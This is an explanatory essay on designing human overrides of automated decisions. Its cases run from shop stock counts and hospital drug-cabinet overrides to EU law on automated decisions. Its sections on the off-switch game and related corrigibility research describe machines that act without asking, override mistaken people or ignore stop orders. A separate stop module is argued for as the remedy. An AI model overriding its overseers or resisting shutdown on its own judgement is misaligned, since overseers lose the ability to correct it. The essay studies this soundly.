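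The worker's report can justify a recount even if the program still rates it as probably wrong. Suppose a recount costs £2 of staff time and an empty shelf that nobody notices costs £50 in lost sales. A recount is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an empty shelf is above 4%. The program put that chance at 1% before the report, which was too low to justify a recount. After the report its estimate is 32%, and a recount would prevent an average of £16 in lost sales, so even the overconfident program should send someone to look. With these costs, it should skip the recount only if its initial estimate was below 0.1%.

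### The off-switch game

The program can wait for a recount, but some systems can act before anyone has a chance to object, or even prevent a person from stopping them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a machine would have a reason to let a person decide. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the machine off.

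Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, and she knows which. Switching off is worth 0. The machine's options have these average values:

- Acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for the person: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the person prevents the bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes a mistake and asking has no drawbacks, waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The machine also has to treat the person's decision as evidence about what she wants. If it treated being switched off as a random event, it would gain nothing by waiting.

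Overconfidence almost removes the machine's reason to wait. If it wrongly estimates the probability of the bad outcome at 0.001, it calculates a value of 9.95 for acting and 9.99 for waiting. The apparent gain from waiting is only 0.04, so if asking takes 0.1 worth of the person's time, the machine will act without asking. It will then get 5 on average, when it could have had 8.9 by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that an agent that is overconfident in this way "will be difficult to correct".

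Making the machine as unsure as possible would leave it of little use. In one set of calculations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

In practice, a system can ask too often. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate, and is so annoying that nobody would want it. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A corrigible machine is one that accepts correction.) A sensible robot would ask only when it was really unsure, which again requires its confidence to be accurate.

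### People who make mistakes

The person in the game above never makes a mistake, but real people can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

The more reliable a machine thinks it is, the more reliable a person has to be before it will give way to her. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with the same probability, *e*, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting for her decision is then worth 9 − 13*e*, which is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than 31% of the time. The overconfident machine estimates the value of waiting as 9.99 − 10.03*e*, so it will wait only for someone who is wrong less than 0.4% of the time. Hardly anyone is that reliable, so a machine like this would override nearly everybody on the basis of its calculation.

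Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a machine whose uncertainty about an action's value follows a bell curve:

gain from waiting = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here μ is the machine's best estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance, which measures its uncertainty. *r* measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's true value, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the machine's preferred choice. As the machine becomes more certain, σ² shrinks towards zero and only the negative term remains, so by the machine's own estimate, waiting for anyone who might overrule it loses value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of uncertainty and human error.

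In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that works out what its owner wants from a series of orders. If the owner sometimes gives poor orders, a robot that acts on its best estimate of her preferences does better on average than one that always obeys. The more mistakes she makes, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but the robot also takes longer to learn from her.

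That result requires the robot to have an accurate model of what people care about. Suppose a delivery robot considers only speed and fuel, and its owner tells it to take a slower, longer road because children are leaving a school on the usual route. No preference between speed and fuel makes her order sensible, so the robot will treat it as a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out something that mattered to the owner obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than if they had always obeyed.

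Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one individually. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. This improved the results of robots with incomplete models and did not harm the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience".

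### When each side knows something different

A person may know exactly what she wants but lack a fact that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete files. The code works on only one version of the person's operating system, the old or the new. She knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version the code works on. It can ask whether to run the code, but it can't tell her what it knows. All four combinations of her version and the code's version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

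| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Person has the new version | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse when she has the old version and agree when she has the new one, for an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant instead runs code for the old version without asking, since that code can do little harm, and asks only about code for the new version. So even a machine that shares the person's aims and knows that she reasons perfectly can have a good reason not to let her decide.

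If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the matching pairs, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. In the shop, the worker could tell the program that the shelf is empty and let it decide, or the program could show her its record of deliveries and let her decide. The effect of sharing only some information is less predictable. Garber and colleagues found cases where, under the best plan, the machine deferred less often when the person had more information or the machine had less.

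The plan worth 1.75 also depends on the assistant correctly identifying which version the code is for. If it mistakes new-version code for old-version code, it will run the code without asking and may crash the computer.

### Machines that are wrong about what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' machine can be unsure, but the possibilities it considers include the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if a programming error excludes the truth.

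In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. Only the person knows which group she is in, and she can tell the machine what to do. In one machine in ten, the programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine calculates +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty machine therefore values the risky action above the safe one in either case (2 or 54, against 1), and takes it whatever she orders.

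A faulty machine meets a person in the unlucky group 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No game is worth more than 2, so people lose on average whatever they tell the machine. A stop button doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine calculates a value of 0 for stopping and at least 2 for continuing, so it continues. It generously assumes that people almost always give the best order, but it is wrong about what they value.

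The result changes if the machine has to stop when told to. The person can then order the safe action and press stop if the machine starts the risky one. Nine machines in ten work and give her 1, and the faulty one gives her 0, so she gets 0.9 on average. Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

A machine that can plan ahead might still avoid situations where its stop button works. Carey considered rewarding the machine for stopping, but a large reward makes even a working machine stop whenever it can. A reward that exactly compensates the machine for stopping fails if the machine can gain anything by avoiding the button. Carey therefore argues for a small, simple stop module that engineers can check rigorously and that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The machine also needs a reason not to remove the module,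 but Carey leaves open how to provide one.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* partly defends the original approach, on the grounds that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly and that machines that disobey don't always do something terrible. In one of its examples, a machine with 100 rounds to play ignores an order to shut down because it could still learn what else the person might want. But it drops the action she objected to and proposes another. The problem disappears if she can also answer "wait". Carey's faulty machine is more dangerous because it goes ahead with the action she tried to stop.

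Other researchers have tried to make machines accept correction without relying on the machines' uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that already tries to serve the person, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts changes to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of goals and proves them sufficient for corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. Both proposals change the machine's goals, and a programmer could still write the new goals incorrectly, whereas a separate stop module is simpler to check.

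### What an unconditional stop costs

A stop that always works lets a mistaken person stop a machine that is right. The off-switch example shows how much is lost when this happens. In the table, the person approves or stops every action, and asking her carries no penalty.

| How often the person decides wrongly | Average value if the action is bad 10% of the time | Average value if the action is bad 0.1% of the time |
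|---|---|---|
| Never | 9.00 | 9.99 |
| 5% | 8.35 | 9.49 |
| 20% | 6.40 | 7.98 |
| 40% | 3.80 | 5.98 |
| Machine acts without asking | 5.00 | 9.95 |

If a machine correctly estimates that 0.1% of its actions are bad, giving the final decision to a person who is wrong 5% of the time reduces the average value by 0.46. If the true figure is 10%, giving that person the final decision raises the average value by 3.35. A designer who can't tell which figure is true should therefore let the person decide if there is more than about a 12% chance that it is 10%. The machine's estimate is 0.1% in both cases, so the designer needs outside evidence, such as a check of past decisions.

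For a person who is wrong 40% of the time, the stop makes things worse in both columns. An unconditional stop therefore suits people who have shown reasonable judgement in the task, not the toddler in the car.

Stopping can also do harm. The game gives it a value of 0, but an airliner's flight computers can't just switch off in the air. Where stopping is safe, a mistaken order to stop loses at most the benefit of the action, while a mistaken order to do something else could do much more damage. A designer can therefore reasonably make such a machine obey every instruction to stop but weigh other instructions against its own information.

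### Learning to defer

If a person can't review every decision, the system has to choose which cases to pass to them. The simplest rule is to pass on any case in which its confidence falls below a fixed level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that this rule doesn't account for how well the person would do. A system for detecting skin cancer may be poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, but if the doctor is even worse, the system should keep those cases. If the doctor is very good at diagnosing another disease, the system should pass on even cases it is fairly confident about.

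A system can learn to defer by training on past cases for which both the correct answer and the person's answer are known. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to hand a case to the person if the person is at least as likely as the system to be right about it. Suppose the system is 70% likely to be right about a scan. It should decide if doctors are right about 60% of similar scans, but hand the scan to a doctor if they are right about 80%.

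One method gives the system an output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer". Training always rewards the system for the correct answer, and also for deferring when the person was right. This lets the system specialise. Suppose the person is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the system is too simple to learn both. The system may do badly on both groups if it is trained alone, but training with the person's answers lets it concentrate on the smaller group and defer on the rest.

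The rule works only if the system can estimate its own chance of being right, which is hardest in unfamiliar conditions. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested seven ways of deferring on about 101,000 eye images, some showing glaucoma. One of the two that used learned deferral had wrongly learned to refer mostly images of diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When Wundram and Baumgartner added visual noise to the images, the same method consistently referred cases it would have got right and kept those it got wrong, so a doctor who reviewed only the referred cases would have missed the errors.

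Some, but not all, of the methods that simply measured the system's uncertainty did better. The study covered only one main set of images. On images from a different camera, none of the systems classified well enough to make a test of deferral meaningful.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar failure in 16 models that classify satellite and aerial images. On clear images, setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on the rest. As simulated cloud and other disturbances grew worse, that benefit shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident models, setting cases aside lowered accuracy on the rest. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the models remained confident enough to keep nearly every case. Adjusting the models' confidence on clear images beforehand didn't help. Lehmann and colleagues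 suggest instead checking how much a new image differs from the training images, but they haven't shown that this solves the problem.

A more elaborate deferral method isn't always better. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used data on heat stress in the Columbia River to test a method that accounted for the cost of each kind of error and the reviewer's accuracy. It ranked likely errors slightly better than a rule based on confidence alone, but the simpler rule led to lower costs, 0.416 a day against 0.567. People's accuracy can also change, which is the subject of *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

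### Using disagreement as evidence

In all of these methods, the decision whether to ask a person comes before she has said anything. The worker at the empty shelf speaks up without being asked, and her report contains information the program could not have predicted from its own data. Reports like hers can also reveal that a program is overconfident, even if the program never detects an error.

Suppose workers check 1,000 shelves chosen at random. If 99% of the program's counts are right, and workers are as reliable as in the first example, they should report about 29 empty shelves. If only 80% are right, they should report about 206. A manager who expected 29 reports and got 206 would know that either the counts or the workers were much less reliable than she had assumed.

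Recounting a few dozen of the disputed shelves would show whether the counts or the workers are at fault. About nine in ten of those shelves will be empty if the counts are the problem, but only about one in twenty will be if the counts really are 99% right and the workers are careless.

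## How can an override be designed so that it works?

A recount shows who was right about the stock on a shelf, but it doesn't by itself bring in more oat milk or prevent the next wrong count. An override works if a correct report changes the outcome in time and a mistaken report does little damage. That takes several practices, because each prevents a different failure. The evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

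| Practice | Failure it prevents | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A way to enter a contrary observation | The person who knows the fact can't record it | Two field studies in which stock counts raised sales |
| An independent check when record and report conflict | A mistaken report replaces a correct record, or a wrong record survives | Hospital safety guidance |
| A safe temporary action | Harm grows while the dispute is open | Reasoning, and a similar rule in aircraft software |
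| Authority and time for the person who decides | Reviewers let everything through | Interviews and statistics from Polish job centres |
| Limits on scope and duration | An exception spreads or outlives its reason | Hospital data on scope, reasoning on duration |
| A stop that the system does not control | A faulty program ignores the order to stop | Mathematical models |
| Protection from penalties | People notice an error and keep quiet | Interviews and professional opinion |
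| Logs that lead to repairs | The same error returns | Hospital case studies |

### A disputed count, step by step

Suppose the invented shop sells three cartons of oat milk a day, and the record shows twelve when the shelf is empty. A procedure built from these practices could run like this:

1. The worker enters a count of zero and ticks the places she has searched.
2. The program keeps both figures and marks the record as disputed.
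3. It orders one case of six cartons, enough for two days, without waiting for approval.
4. Within a day, a colleague who can't see either figure counts again, starting where the last delivery went.
5. If she finds none, the record becomes zero. The program leaves the days without stock out of its sales forecast and places its usual order, minus the six cartons on their way. If she finds twelve behind the freezer, the record stays at twelve and the program subtracts the extra six from its next order.
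6. The log stores the result and the likely cause, and the program adjusts the weight it gives to later reports.

The colleague needs the authority to change the record herself and paid time to do the recount. If nobody recounts in time, the program alerts the manager and may order only one more case, so an unchecked report can bring in at most twelve cartons.

The weight should change slowly. If recounts have upheld 16 of the last 20 reports (80%), one more result moves the figure to 81% or 76%. It is probably best to calculate the figure for the whole shop at first rather than for each worker, because a new worker with two correct reports would drop from 100% to 67% after one honest mistake. The drawback is that a careless worker benefits from her colleagues' good record. Even trusted reports need an occasional recount, because without one the program can't detect a drop in their reliability.

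For oat milk, the procedure costs much less than it saves. As before, a recount costs £2 and an empty shelf that nobody notices costs £50 in lost sales. If the shop gets 100 reports a month and 80 are right, the recounts cost £200 and prevent £4,000 in lost sales. The 20 wrong reports bring in 120 unneeded cartons. If a tenth of those expire, at £1.50 each, the shop loses £18. At these prices, the procedure would pay for itself even if only 6% of reports were right.

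If each false report wasted £30 of fresh salmon, however, at least 40% of reports would have to be right to justify ordering without a recount. A shop with less reliable reports should recount first. Dishonest reports are harder to deal with. A worker who had stolen the twelve cartons could report them missing, and the recount would confirm that the shelf was empty without showing why. A log that shows repeated corrections on the same shift might reveal the theft.

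The field studies of stock counts support correcting the record. The temporary order, the second count by someone who can't see the figures, and the adjustable weight are suggestions based on reasoning.

### Drug cabinets in hospitals

Hospitals have long used an automated supply system that people can override. Nearly all US hospitals have automated dispensing cabinets, which are computer-controlled drug cupboards. *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* (Grissinger, 2015) describes two ways to get a drug out of one. In normal release, a pharmacist checks the doctor's order for allergies, unsafe doses and dangerous combinations before a nurse can remove the drug. In emergency release, the nurse overrides the cabinet and takes the drug before the pharmacist's check, because waiting would harm the patient.

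Emergency departments depend on medication overrides. According to Relias Media's *Medication Overrides Pose Much Higher Level of Risk*, staff can take drugs with override status for any patient at any time, without a written order. But people also use the override when there is no emergency. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study that found many overrides in one children's emergency department were avoidable. AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* reports a finding that staff too often see the override as a routine step.

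When the normal release of drugs is slow, nurses have a reason to override the dispensing cabinet. *Nurses’ perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets* reports a survey at two medical centres in Qatar. Nurses found the usual wait acceptable, but 37 written comments were complaints about delays, especially for urgent drugs.

Miller, Shah and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Medications Removed from Automated Dispensing Machines Using the Override Function*, examined all 59 overrides at a US psychiatric hospital from May to July 2006. They judged 50 appropriate. The other nine involved errors, such as a wrong drug, a wrong dose or a missing doctor's order. The pharmacy was open day and night, so nurses weren't using the override to get drugs while it was closed.

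Nurses also skipped barcode scans more often after an override. They normally scanned the drug and the patient's armband 97% of the time, but only 63% and 58% of the time, respectively, after an override. Nurses have less time to scan in an emergency, but that is also when no pharmacist has checked the order. Miller and colleagues didn't measure errors when drugs were released normally, so their figures don't show how much risk the override added.

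Most override errors do no lasting harm. Grissinger analysed 583 reports of errors involving overrides in Pennsylvania in 2013 and 2014. Only two described harm to a patient, and 449 involved dispensing cabinets. Fewer than a quarter of the reports came from intensive care units and emergency departments, where most real emergencies probably occur. The reports cover only errors, so they don't show how many overrides went well.

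### The fatal error in Nashville

On 26 December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, gave a 75-year-old patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, as AORN (2022), a nurses' association, recounts. The patient was waiting for a scan and had asked for something to ease her anxiety. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that works to prevent drug errors, reconstructed the events in 2019. ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* gives this sequence:

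1. A doctor ordered Versed, a brand name for the sedative midazolam, and a pharmacist approved the order within minutes.
2. The nurse typed "VE" under the patient's name. The cabinet was searching by generic name, so it found nothing.
3. She switched to the override, typed "VE" again and chose the first result, vecuronium. This drug paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.
4. A red box on the screen warned that the drug should go with an urgent order, but the cabinet opened.
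5. She turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions without reading the name on the front. She also missed or misunderstood a warning on its seal that the drug causes paralysis.
6. She gave the injection and left. About half an hour later, a hospital transporter found the patient unresponsive. Doctors restarted her heart, but she had severe brain damage and died the next day.

The nurse didn't need the override, because the pharmacist had already approved the right drug. But the normal route was too hard to use, since a search for the name on the doctor's order found nothing. Typing two letters and tapping a few times was enough for the emergency override to release a drug that kills a patient who isn't on a ventilator, which made it too easy to use.

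ISMP's recommendations address both faults. Cabinets should search brand and generic names together, so that fewer people turn to the override, and should require at least five letters, since typing "Verse" would not have brought up vecuronium. Before releasing a paralysing drug, the cabinet should prompt the nurse to give its purpose, without offering "other" as an answer, and to confirm that the patient is or will be on a ventilator. For selected drugs, a second practitioner should check the patient, drug, strength and reason at the cabinet. Nurses should scan every drug before giving it.

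These recommendations come from analysing accidents, not from trials, and some are weaker than they sound. ISMP notes that a cabinet may be unable to withhold a drug based on the nurse's answer, so a nurse in a hurry could click through the question. *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the manufacturers Omnicell and BD Pyxis later added a five-letter search, but hospitals have to opt in.

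A second check also takes another person's time. In *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices*, only 17% of US health systems and 36% of single hospitals reported that a witness verifies the stocking of controlled drugs in cabinets. Stocking is less urgent than an override, so a witness should be easier to find.

Normal release can fail too. The Patient Safety Authority's *Newsletter August 2025* (2025) describes another patient who died after being given a paralysing drug by mistake. The error began in the pharmacy, where the drug was stored next to the intended one in a refrigerated area.

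### How much friction an override needs

How difficult an override should be depends on how much harm a delay and a mistake would each cause. Naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, should be quick to obtain, because a delay can kill and an unneeded dose usually does little harm. Vecuronium is a harder case, because a mistaken dose can kill but doctors sometimes need the drug at once to put a patient on a ventilator. ISMP recommends keeping such drugs in a sealed box or in a kit for that procedure. This is better than slowing everyone down, because the drug is hard to pick up by accident but still easy to find for someone who wants it.

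Warnings are an easier kind of friction to add, but people stop heeding them. In one case that Grissinger describes, a pharmacist typed a patient's weight into the dose field for heparin, a blood thinner. The software correctly warned about the dose but let the pharmacist override the warning. The pump also raised a correct alert, but a nurse was able to dismiss it and programmed the pump by hand. The patient received 5,476 units in an hour instead of 962.

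Grissinger mostly blames badly designed warnings for errors like this. In a study he cites, doctors overrode 91% of drug-allergy warnings, and reviewers considered more than a third of the warnings inappropriate. He recommends removing low-value warnings and asking doctors to explain an override only when the possible harm is severe, since people soon learn to dismiss a question that appears every time.

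### Limits, deadlines and stops

Hospitals limit overrides to a list of drugs that nurses may take without a pharmacist's check. ISMP wants only a handful of drugs on it, but simplifying the list may matter more than shortening it. *Quality improvement and reconciliation process for automated dispensing cabinet medication overrides* (Rhodes, Bondi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the University of Chicago's hospitals stopped using different lists for different wards. The number of drugs on the list rose from 80 to 106, while the number of cabinet settings that staff had to maintain fell from 5,600 to 541. The share of overrides that followed the policy rose from 59% to 98%. Part of that gain may have come from the longer list, which allows some overrides that used to break the policy.

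An override can also have a time limit. *Safe Medication Practices* (2007), a Canadian column, recommends restricting or eliminating the cabinets' "critical override" function except while the computer system is down. In the shop, a manager who raises the oat milk order for a street festival could set the change to end on Monday, so that the shop doesn't overorder for weeks. But the program should ask the manager before it returns to its old behaviour. Otherwise it could keep undoing a correction that is still needed, as MCAS did when pilots corrected it on the 737 MAX.

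A stop has to work even if the program is faulty. Suppose a bad update sets every stock count in the shop to zero and the program starts ordering thousands of products. A button that signals the program to cancel its orders depends on the same faulty software. It is safer to let the manager cut the connection to the supplier, or to have the supplier hold any order above a certain size until a person confirms it. Someone then has to order by hand until the program is repaired, so the shop should practise this occasionally.

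### Reporting without fear

A court convicted the Nashville nurse, RaDonda Vaught. AORN says the case had a chilling effect on the profession and asks how many nurses will now risk reporting their own mistakes. This fear is reasonable, but confirming it would require comparing the number of reports before and after the case. The Polish job-centre clerks' fear of repercussions is more direct evidence that penalties keep people quiet.

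An organisation can promise not to punish honest reports, including mistaken ones, while still acting against people who lie. In the shop, a worker's performance review shouldn't mention that she overlooked a pallet. Some cases will remain disputed. Vaught skipped several basic checks, and many people would hold a nurse partly responsible for that even though the cabinet made the error easier to make.

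Hospitals need such reports, along with their override logs, to find and fix causes. Grissinger describes a nurse who mistook a "2" in a comment for a 2 mg dose of warfarin, another blood thinner, and gave it without an order. The pharmacy found the error the next day while reviewing the list of overrides, soon enough to learn what had misled her. The review by Miller and colleagues led managers at the psychiatric hospital to shorten the override list, require a reason before release and stop stocking one injection that staff could confuse with others.

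A log is useful only if its entries are accurate. In *Nurses' perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, 49 of 52 operating-room nurses said that colleagues in their unit took drugs every day while someone else was logged in. A manager who used such a log to punish people could easily punish the wrong person.

### What reviewers want from the screen

Most of these practices concern a person who already knows something is wrong, but a reviewer of an AI system's decisions often has to find the errors first. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people with grading experience and asked them to check an AI system's marks. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each.

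Most participants started by regrading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They then designed better screens on paper. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark, and one of them also separated finding errors from fixing them. Another proposal was to give the AI system new instructions and have it regrade the answers. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job satisfaction to produce twelve points for designers to consider, including making the reviewer's role clear, showing the effect of each correction and keeping the workload manageable.

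Some of the participants' ideas could make confident errors harder to correct. One wanted to "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in", which uses limited time well if the confidence is accurate. But an overconfident system's worst mistakes would be at the bottom of that list. A reviewer with time for 20 answers could take 15 from the top and five at random from the rest.

Asking the AI system to grade again also leaves the decision with the system. In Chen and colleagues' medical experiment, rejecting an answer without explaining why achieved little, so the reviewer needs a way to explain the mistake and the power to set the mark herself if the system repeats it. The workshops produced only designs on paper, so they show what reviewers wanted but not whether the designs would help reviewers catch more errors.

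### When there is no reviewer on site

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) proposes rules for AI systems that diagnose patients in sub-Saharan Africa without a clinician's review. A patient or clinician should be able to ask for a human review of any result before anyone acts on it, and health authorities should verify that this is possible before they buy the system. Brown and Yamoah call these rules hypotheses for future research, not conclusions from evidence.

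One of their own examples shows how hard this would be. In Tanzania, clinics use software to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays because trained readers are scarce. A patient who is still coughing after a negative result may have good reason to doubt it, but there may be nobody nearby who can read the X-ray. A specialist elsewhere could review it, or the clinic could order a laboratory test. Either would take time and money, and if every patient asked for a review, the software would save specialists little work.

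To contest the result, she also has to know that software read her X-ray. Brown and Yamoah write that patients in these programmes are not told this. They would require clinics to explain it in plain language, along with the right to a human review.

### How to tell whether an override works

Many organisations count how often people override a system, but this count alone doesn't measure how well people catch the system's mistakes. Suppose two programs each make 1,000 decisions, and people override ten from each, a rate of 1%. The first program made ten mistakes, and people caught them all. The second made 200, of which people caught eight, and their other two overrides reversed correct decisions.

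Real override rates are just as hard to interpret. At the University of Chicago's hospitals, the override rate fell only from 1.4% to 1.2% while compliance with the policy rose from 59% to 98%. For every 100,000 drug removals, that would mean about 574 overrides broke the policy before the change and 24 afterwards. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies of prescribing software, found that doctors overrode 46% to 96% of warnings and that 29% to 100% of those overrides were appropriate.

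Hospitals also differ in what they count as an override. Some cabinets have no link to pharmacists' approvals, and every removal from these cabinets looks like an override, according to American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets*. Said, Joosub and colleagues note in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* that no national standard exists for an acceptable rate. A sudden change in the rate is still a good reason to investigate.

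The share of overrides that an independent check upholds is a more useful measure. For the psychiatric hospital, it was 50 of 59, or 85%. A low share suggests that the override is too easy to use or that people have poor information. A share close to 100% can also be a bad sign. Oat milk reports are worth making even if only 6% are right, so if 98% are right, workers may be reporting only when they are certain and leaving many empty shelves unreported.

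The time to correction should be measured from the first report until the outcome changes. Officials in Telangana agreed that Bismillah Bee's family didn't own the car but still refused her a ration card, so measuring only until they admitted the error would have counted her case as corrected while she still had no card. The figure should also include open cases. If nine disputes take a day each and a tenth is still open after two months, the average for settled cases is one day, which leaves out the case that most needs attention.

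Neither measure includes errors that nobody reported. To find those, the shop has to check a random sample of decisions that nobody contested. Suppose it stocks 6,000 products, and in one month workers report 100 empty shelves, 80 of them correctly. A manager visits 200 of the other 5,900 shelves and finds six that are empty although the record shows stock. That 3% rate suggests about 177 unreported empty shelves in the whole shop. Workers would have caught only 80 of about 257 empty shelves, or 31%, even though 80% of their reports were right.

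A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate. The true number of unreported empty shelves could be from about 65 to 380, so workers may have caught as many as 55% or as few as 17%. If the manager repeats the check every month, the estimate will become more precise, and she can see whether a change to the reporting procedure has helped.

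## What do laws require, and what can a wronged person obtain?

The law probably won't require the invented shop to listen to a worker about oat milk, but it may offer protection when software helps decide who gets a loan or loses a job. It may require that a person can overrule the software, let the person affected ask for a review, or make a company pay for the harm. These protections mostly belong to the official overseer or the person affected. Anyone else who knows the system is wrong usually gets no power to correct it.

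### A duty to make overrides possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer must build in suitable controls, tell the organisation using the system what measures to take, or do both. According to the European Commission's text, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, an overseer of hiring software could ignore its ranking of applicants or reverse a rejection.

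For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

Nobody can rely on these duties yet, because the EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules. The Act covers only AI systems, so it probably would not cover ordinary rule-following software like the Post Office's Horizon.

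Even a company that wants to comply may lack the information it needs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with an Italian bank on a design for hiring software built on another company's language model. The Act makes the hiring software's developer responsible for compliance, but the developer may not know enough about the underlying model to show that the system meets the rules. Recruiters who use the software know even less, so they may struggle to tell when to overrule it.

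### The right to have a person decide

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, and it covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use machine learning. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

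An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In each case the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The word "solely" matters because an organisation could let software decide and have an employee sign the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman identified only as OQ had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrets, refused to explain what had gone into it. It also argued that it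 only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

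The same reasoning might apply inside a single organisation. Polish job-centre clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the computer's profiles, so a court could conclude that the computer was effectively making the decision. But SCHUFA involved two companies, and the ruling doesn't settle what happens when one organisation both produces the score and signs the decision.

The ruling answered a question about the law and sent OQ's case back to the German court, but it didn't get her a loan. By then, more than five years had passed since she complained to the data protection authority.

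### The right to an explanation

It is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her even suggested that she was creditworthy.

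The court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that had produced her result. The company couldn't meet this duty by sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, since neither would be concise and easy to understand. It might meet the duty by telling her how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. For example, a lender could tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her if she had lived at the same address for two years instead of one.

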